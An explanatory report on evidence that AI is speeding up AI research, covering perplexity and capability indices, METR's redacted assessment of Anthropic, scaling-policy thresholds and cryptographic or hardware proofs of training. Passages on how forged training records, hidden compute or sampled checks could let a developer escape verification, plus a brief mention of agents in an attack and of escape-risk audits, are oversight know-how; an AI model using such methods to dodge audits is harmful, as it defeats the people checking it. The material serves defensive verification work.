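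In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gets a higher figure for how much labour is needed to double overall progress. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If only the algorithms speed up, she estimates that they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She also assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the labour needed rises with the square of the pace of algorithmic discovery. A two- to threefold speedup therefore takes four to nine times the labour. This requirement rises as researchers use up the easier ideas, and she guesses that it may now be about ten times.

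Cotra notes that ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement only weakly supports the poll, because the answer depends so much on the model. Under Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research nearly four times as fast (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), which is well above any published estimate.

### Perplexity at OpenAI

Measuring the models themselves avoids some of these assumptions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in autumn 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's base models (the products of pretraining) predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company holds back from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

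For each token in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the next three tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03, so the perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

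| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (assuming natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing major new mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The improvements look small partly because no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero. Some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible log-perplexity on this text were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30.

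Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, even though GPT-5.2 is much more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress over that period came from training models to reason.

The base models then improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation". This is a useful admission because OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its AI can do research. But OpenAI doesn't give a percentage, and it also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

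The scores are hard to compare between companies because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total error of 1,000. The log-perplexity is 0.80 for a model that divides the file into 1,250 tokens and 0.91 for one that uses 1,100. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how its models divide text after GPT-4. Because the newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and normally needs fewer tokens, an uncorrected graph would make later models look slightly worse than they are.

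Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to divide the error by the text's length in bytes instead, so that the number of tokens doesn't affect the score. They would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

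### How ECI and AECI combine benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models, using dozens of benchmarks. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models take every test and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, with a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

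C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting finds the values that best reproduce all the known results.

For example, on a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 95%. The second 20-point increase in capability adds much less to the score than the first because the score is approaching 100%. Measuring the strongest models then requires harder benchmarks, and if few exist, the estimates of those models' capabilities become less certain.

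AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index and probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that AECI gives more weight to coding and to long tasks with tools, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. Outsiders can't recalculate AECI without the internal results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

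### How a score becomes "twice as fast"

The zero point of the AECI scale is arbitrary, so a score of 160 is not twice as good as a score of 80. Analysts therefore compare slopes, the number of points gained per year. If a company's best model gained 12 points in the year before October 2025 and 23 points in the year after, progress was about 1.9 times as fast (23/12). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI slopes to estimate that the rate of progress had roughly doubled.

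Taking the ratio of the two slopes removes some errors. According to Todd, Anthropic anchored AECI to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its newer scores too high. If the mistake stretched the whole scale by 10%, both slopes would be 10% too steep and their ratio would stay the same.

The choice of dates and models has a larger effect. Todd reads AECI as showing that Mythos Preview delivered roughly six months of progress in two months, a ratio of three. If full release took another month, the ratio would be two. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

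Comparing Anthropic only with its own past can also mislead. Outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and found it roughly on the industry trend. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. He also thinks an unusually large training run is a likely explanation, and a ratio of slopes can't distinguish that from help from AI.

### Anthropic's system cards and its threshold

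In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, Anthropic judged that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. It said the acceleration was mainly in engineering, and less in research judgement. Anthropic also reported no such doubling in its card for Claude Opus 5. By September, according to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and he gives about 1.7 for a Haiku model's card. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its April judgement, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from faster progress and how much from a different way of measuring.

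The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra paraphrases the version that took effect in July 2026 as having two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
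2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Under this wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold by expecting a doubling that it can plausibly attribute to AI, without having measured the doubling or proved its cause. The threshold is therefore more cautious than the phrase "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" might suggest. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, comparing later progress with that period will understate AI's total effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

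On 5 November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have published the report. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* came out at the end of November, but it mainly proposes legislation and describes voluntary steps. The delay may have a legal cause. Mowshowitz notes that, following its stock-market listing, Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which publishing new figures about the company carries extra legal risk.

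## Assessments by outsiders with inside access

METR published an outside analysis of Anthropic's pace while Anthropic was preparing its own. METR's report of 5 November 2026 is a high-access assessment, in which a developer lets outsiders see its internal data and interview its staff. This kind of review can cover things that tests of released products wouldn't reveal, including unreleased models. The developer may still control what the reviewers publish, so readers have to decide how far to trust reviewers whose evidence they can't see.

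### What Anthropic showed METR

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from its report, METR lists what it received, including:

- benchmark scores and AECI values for internal models, with sample tasks
- historical figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models
- records of training compute, staff numbers, and who contributed to which advances
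- counts of code written, and spending on running AI agents
- staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, under an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. Their help must have saved a lot of time, but it also means the analysis wasn't fully independent.

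Anthropic refused a small number of requests for information it considered too sensitive. Even so, the access exceeded METR's expectations, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Those records included three recent models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. For unreleased models, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using them, according to Brinsa. Release dates can misrepresent a company's pace. Suppose a company finishes equally large improvements in months 0, 6 and 12, but shortens the wait before release from six months to four and then to two. The public gets the models in months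 6, 10 and 14, which are four months apart instead of six, so progress seems 1.5 times as fast as it is.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and runs on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR's *Featured Research* page discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to run them, which it also uses for its own research. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, though its criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that this hasn't made it timid.

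### How much faster

In METR's main measurement, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some important uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume something about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

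To see why such an assumption matters, suppose three successive models, released a year apart, solve 60%, 75% and 90% of the tasks in a test. Counted in percentage points, progress was steady, at 15 points a year. But the last tasks in a test are often the hardest, so an analyst might instead use the logarithm of the odds of success, as the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index does:

ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.69

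ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10

The same results now make progress appear 1.6 times as fast in the second year. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration, so the benchmarks alone don't establish that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

Scores for Anthropic's newer, unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend line, which makes a lasting change in the rate of improvement more likely. With public models only, Mowshowitz notes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at its old rate. A single jump would raise the average for the year but would not be evidence of faster improvement the next year.

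The ratio also depends on the earlier period, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive. Reasoning models also arrived during those earlier years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress across the industry has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Some of Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from a change in training methods that its competitors also made.

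Based on benchmarks and other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or another model can grade, such as making code pass its tests. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) lists the focus on such tasks among METR's caveats, because progress on messier work may be slower.

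However, a German translation of METR's text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes two further reasons why METR may have underestimated the acceleration: some growth rates had recently risen again, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR saw Anthropic's figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute could have caused it only by growing faster than before. For example, if Anthropic tripled its training compute every year, and each tripling added eight points to its AECI score, compute would contribute eight points a year both before and after October 2025, and couldn't explain why the total rose faster in the later period. METR's conclusion counts against Todd's suggestion that an unusually large training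 run explains the jump at Mythos Preview, at least as an account of the whole year.

Ruling out compute still leaves several possible causes. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

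METR subjectively estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports this estimate. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, the estimate could mean that AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.7 (2/1.2). So even if the pace has doubled, AI alone may not have doubled it.

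Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full report, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Readers therefore have much less to go on here than for the benchmark estimate:

| METR's finding | Type of finding | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Measurement, sensitive to assumptions | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models |
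| Faster growth in training compute isn't the cause | Inference from records | Anthropic's figures on training compute |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled | Judgment of most of the team | AECI, plus evidence that Anthropic redacted |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Judgment | Interviews, surveys and redacted evidence |
| No major bottleneck in the next 12 months | Judgment, held without confidence | Redacted analysis |

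### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and say whether important findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

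This agreement gives readers some protection, because Anthropic couldn't hide evidence without readers knowing it had done so, and METR kept control of its conclusions. But if METR misread the evidence, nobody outside the two organisations can find the mistake.

In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

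The argument about helping competitors is reasonable for some of the evidence. If METR's full report identifies the training method that produced the largest gain, publishing that detail could save a competitor months of work. The argument is less convincing for summary figures. A range for the growth in Anthropic's research staff could help readers judge whether hiring explains the acceleration, but it would teach competitors little about how to train a model. Outsiders don't know how much of the redacted evidence would be similarly harmless to publish.

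Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low estimate of the acceleration, so readers can't simply assume that it hid evidence to make the figure look larger or smaller. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose products improve twice as fast. A high figure would also support Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But it would bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and might attract regulation.

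There is some reason to trust METR's judgment. Mowshowitz reports that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. According to the translated text, acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. METR changed its mind after seeing the records, which suggests it wasn't trying to confirm an existing belief. However, a surprising conclusion needs strong evidence, and most of the strongest evidence is missing from the public version. METR admits that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

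A second reviewer with the same access could reduce that reliance. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of it. Suppose another group received the same records and chose its models, dates and statistical assumptions before seeing METR's. If it also found that AI caused most of the acceleration, readers would have more reason to believe the finding, even without seeing the evidence. If it put AI's share at 30%, readers would learn that the answer depends heavily on who interprets the records. The group should include people with no stake in METR's earlier forecasts, and it should rerun a sample of the benchmarks itself.

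A second reviewer would also depend on Anthropic to supply complete records, so selective or mistaken records could lead both groups to the same wrong answer. Reviewers could lower this risk by choosing some records at random, or by comparing what the company told them with documents it had to prepare for other purposes, such as its accounts.

Assessments with inside access aren't always redacted so heavily. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A report on why research is speeding up is harder to publish, because the causes are the trade secrets. The pilot also shows that four competing companies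 can take part in one exercise. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic, so there is no comparable figure for the others.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has also checked the claims about automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. This is easier than measuring acceleration because the reviewer starts with a written argument and can assess whether the evidence supports it.

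Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Besides its objections to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". It also criticized Anthropic for considering the danger of AI automating research completely, but not the danger of AI speeding it up substantially before then.

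METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

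METR could compare the public version of the August report with a private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

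The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but misleading. No measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.00, and a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the risk report itself.

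METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about whether they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. Models can cross such a threshold while the immediate danger is low, because it is meant to leave time to prepare.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic was more cautious in its stock-market filing in early November, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

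METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter, because its baseline is Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a pace twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.7 times the policy's (2/1.2). The difference matters because METR itself warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

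However, expecting a doubling is enough to reach the threshold. The central estimate is about two, most of the acceleration is credited to AI, and no major obstacle is in sight, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect a doubling. Cotra's reading therefore seems more likely than not to be right, although the evidence that could confirm it is in the redacted part of METR's report.

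### Does a doubled pace mean a self-sustaining loop?

Recursive self-improvement, in the full sense, is a self-sustaining loop in which each step of progress improves the AI that works on the next. With a company's progress divided into equal steps, such as ten AECI points each, every step would take less time than the last. If a step used to take six months and now takes three, the pace has doubled, but in a self-sustaining loop the time per step would keep falling.

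Let m be the factor by which the pace changes from one step to the next. If m is above 1, the steps get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, Greenblatt's rule of thumb for labour and computing power gives

m = u^0.55 / d

Here u is how much one step multiplies researchers' effective labour, and d is how much more research the next step needs because the easier ideas are gone. If each step multiplies effective labour by 1.5, u^0.55 is about 1.25.

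| Extra research needed for each new step | m | Length of three successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15% more (d = 1.15) | 1.09 | 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5 months |
| 25% more (d = 1.25) | 1.00 | 3.0, 3.0 and 3.0 months |
| 40% more (d = 1.40) | 0.89 | 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 months |

AI makes researchers 50% more productive at every step in all three rows, but only the first row describes a self-sustaining loop. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI helps its staff more and more while its progress slows.

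The middle row reflects an argument by Cotra. Before AI helped much, companies kept a steady pace by hiring people and adding chips as research got harder. At twice the pace, a company uses up the easier ideas twice as fast but doesn't hire any faster, so AI's contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace. If Anthropic's doubled pace lasts, that will be evidence of some feedback from AI to AI research, though not enough to make progress accelerate further.

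We can't determine m from METR's published results. The figure of 1.9 compares the average rate after October 2025 with the average rate before it, and both averages would be the same whether the latest steps were getting shorter or staying constant. Some growth rates have risen recently, which hints that m may be above 1. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Even if there is no bottleneck, progress could continue without accelerating.

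Cotra's subtitle states that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Whether it compounds is the uncertain part, and small differences in m have large effects. If the first step takes three months and m stays constant, the total time for an unlimited number of steps is

3 × m / (m − 1) months

This comes to 13 months if m is 1.3 and 33 months if m is 1.1. If m is 1 or less, the total is infinite. Real progress would run into physical limits long before completing infinitely many steps, but the calculation shows how sensitive such forecasts are to m. An estimate of acceleration that could be 1.3 or 3 is much too rough to tell these cases apart.

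The value of u may also be smaller than benchmarks suggest. Naam found that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly on the company's internal work than on benchmark tasks. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and in McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A self-sustaining loop can include people, but as AI gets faster, the work only people can do takes up a larger share of the time. However, METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part, which would weaken this argument.

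A better test would measure AI's contribution at each step. When a new internal model is ready, the company could randomly assign some research teams to keep the previous model for a month while the others switch. People who don't know which team used which model would grade the results. Researchers may object less to using an older model than METR's open-source developers did to working without AI. Repeating the test for several generations would show whether each new model adds more than the last. The company would also need to record how long each step takes and how quickly it is adding staff and chips, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a larger budget for a self-improvement loop.

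### Levels of access

"Independent evaluation" can mean anything from a few questions typed into a public chatbot to months inside a company. The amount of access determines which claims an auditor can check:

| What the auditor can use | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | Whether its behaviour has changed | Why it changed, and what internal models can do |
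| The developer's private reports | Whether the public version is a fair summary | Whether the underlying data are right |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Trends in unreleased models, computing power and staffing | Whether the records are complete, and how the models behave in use |
| Internal models, on the same terms as employees | Whether those models perform as reported, and whether they learn between sessions | How the developer trained them |
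| Weights, training code and logs | Whether the weights changed, and on what data | Whether the developer has hidden another model or training run |

METR based its August review on private reports and its acceleration assessment on records and interviews. Neither could show directly whether an internal Anthropic model learns from its users. To check that, an auditor would need access to the models to run the test with invented facts on an internal assistant.

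More access doesn't help the public much if auditors can't report what they find. An auditor with employee-level access who can publish only a one-line verdict could give readers less to check than one who tests the public product and releases every question and answer. When a company announces an outside evaluation, it should therefore say what the evaluators can see and what they can publish without its permission.

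### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has promised to go further and host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on a continuing basis. The promise is part of the commitment to "pacing the frontier" that followed Amodei's essay of 12 September. McCandlish wrote that METR's assessment began well before this commitment and is separate from it, so the November report doesn't show what embedded evaluators can do.

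Anthropic has also granted METR employee-level access to its models, according to a Reuters headline of 15 October that Brinsa lists among his sources. This could fill the largest practical gap in the November assessment, which METR carried out without using the unreleased models. How much it helps will depend partly on whether METR can use new models as soon as employees can, and whether it can switch off safeguards that hide a model's capabilities. No findings from this access appear to be public as of early December 2026.

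OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, but there appears to be no public account of whether they have started work or what they are allowed to see. OpenAI has given outsiders access for a narrower purpose, to investigate how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. METR lists that August investigation among its research and labels it a "Partnership". The investigation can establish what happened during a few days in July, but not whether OpenAI's research is speeding up.

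The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they would be present when a company's models change. Two of the three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment finished training while METR was there, and its estimate was higher because it included the newest models. If a company's next model arrives a month after the reviewers leave, their figures will be out of date. Evaluators who stay could measure each new model in the same way. Those consistent measurements are also needed to find out whether the steps from one model to the next are getting shorter.

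## Technical proofs of how a model was trained

Reviewers who read a developer's internal records have to trust that the records are genuine and complete. A technical proof would reduce the need for trust, because the developer would produce hard-to-fake evidence during training, which a verifier could check without the developer publishing its method. Researchers have built such proofs for fairly small models, but no frontier developer appears to have published one for a model it sells.

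### Re-execution

The most obvious check is to repeat the whole training run and see whether it produces the same model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, calls this unworkable because it would take as much computing as the original run and developers wouldn't want to hand over their data, weights and settings. Re-execution instead repeats only a few randomly chosen parts of the run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version, and *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) gave the approach its usual name.

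The method relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a file's hash today, keep the file secret, and prove a year later that the file hasn't changed.

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model by reinforcement learning on its customers' corrections. The check would work like this:

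1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and end, the internal state of the optimiser, and the order of the data.
2. It hashes all of this, along with the training code, and gives the hashes to the verifier.
3. The verifier then chooses some segments at random.
4. The developer hands over the files for those segments. The verifier checks them against the hashes, reruns the training from the saved starting point, and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer saved.

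A long run has thousands of segments, so developers can combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. They hash each pair of hashes together, then each pair of results, until only one hash is left. This root hash commits the developer to every hash beneath it. With 1,024 segments, the verifier needs only ten other hashes to confirm that a segment belongs to the tree.

The random choice has to come after the commitment, or the developer could do honest work only on the segments it expects the verifier to check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests using random numbers that don't exist when the developer commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

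The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts with the weights that the previous one produced. Otherwise, a developer could join honest segments from unrelated runs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) handle this by adding a small fingerprint of the weights to a signed record before and after every update, and replaying a random sample of the updates. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

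Re-execution reveals the training method to whoever reruns the segments, though not to the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses rerunning parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but few, if any, such data centres exist.

### How many segments to check

If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

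1 − (1 − s)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 100 checks all miss is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the verifier finds a false segment 63% of the time. With 300 checks, this rises to 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
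| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks needed to catch a fake depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the length of the run. If a run has 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the training. But a developer that faked ten of those segments would have a 97% chance of escaping detection. Sampling can therefore expose a largely invented training run, but it is likely to miss a small deception, such as a brief round of training on the answers to a benchmark.

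Nguyen and colleagues found that their detection rates roughly matched the formula, although their networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They also tried to detect cheating from summary statistics for each training step. This failed when the cheater copied statistics from a genuine run, and only re-execution exposed the cheating. So a developer's published training curves are weak evidence that the training took place.

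### Rounding, forgery and unrecorded work

Honest replays don't match exactly, because chips round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Such differences accumulate over many steps. *Proof-of-Learning* concludes that this prevents a verifier from reproducing an entire run, so the replayed segments must be short.

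The verifier then has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the replay ended 0.01 units from the saved result, the mismatch is 0.1%. A limit loose enough to accept honest work also gives cheaters some room. Liu and Sharma try to avoid this problem by saving each training step in a form that software can replay exactly.

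Forged records are a more serious problem. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers built records that passed the Proof-of-Learning check and took fewer resources to produce than honest training. To make forgery harder, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that the developer can't later try thousands of seeds to find one that suits a false record.

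Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it. Suppose a sentence has a log-probability of −40 at one checkpoint, −31 at the next and −36 at a later one. The temporary rise suggests that the model trained on the sentence between the first two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues' methods caught all the known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. Liu and Sharma object that such a test can confirm that the developer used the declared data without revealing that it secretly added more.

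Even a genuine training record can mislead, because replaying it shows which text changed the weights but not who wrote it. A developer could present text written by its staff as customer corrections, or claim that a model taught itself when a stronger model wrote the answers. To check a claim of self-improvement, the verifier would also have to regenerate some of the training answers from the saved weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes data and code designed to defeat partial re-execution in its list of problems that still need research.

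The record also leaves out anything the developer did on other machines. It might have trained a secret model and used that model's answers as data, or run the same experiment forty times and submitted only the best result. Accounting for all the computing in a data centre would partly address this. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available over 30 days. If verified work explains 285,000 of them, the developer could have used the remaining 15,000 to run 500 chips all month on something else. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate the total, or network taps that intercept data passing between chips. Neither would detect chips in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

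### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware could sign a record of training as it happens, so nobody would have to rerun the training to check it. The training would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that other software can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the program that runs there and signs the hash with a secret key. If the signed record also included hashes of the data and the weights, it could show that the program produced those weights from that data, without revealing any of the three.

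Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this feature, which it calls confidential computing. Its main purpose is to protect customers' data and models. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. A useful proof would have to combine the records from every chip in a frontier training run.

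The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the secret key. This is a lot to assume when the developer under examination has the machines in its building and could use an extracted key to sign false records. Liu and Sharma's practical system makes a similar assumption about software, since it relies on a disguised program that the developer supposedly can't copy or alter.

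Petrie and colleagues propose stronger hardware, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could sign detailed records and combine them with those from other devices into a simple statement, for instance that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys.

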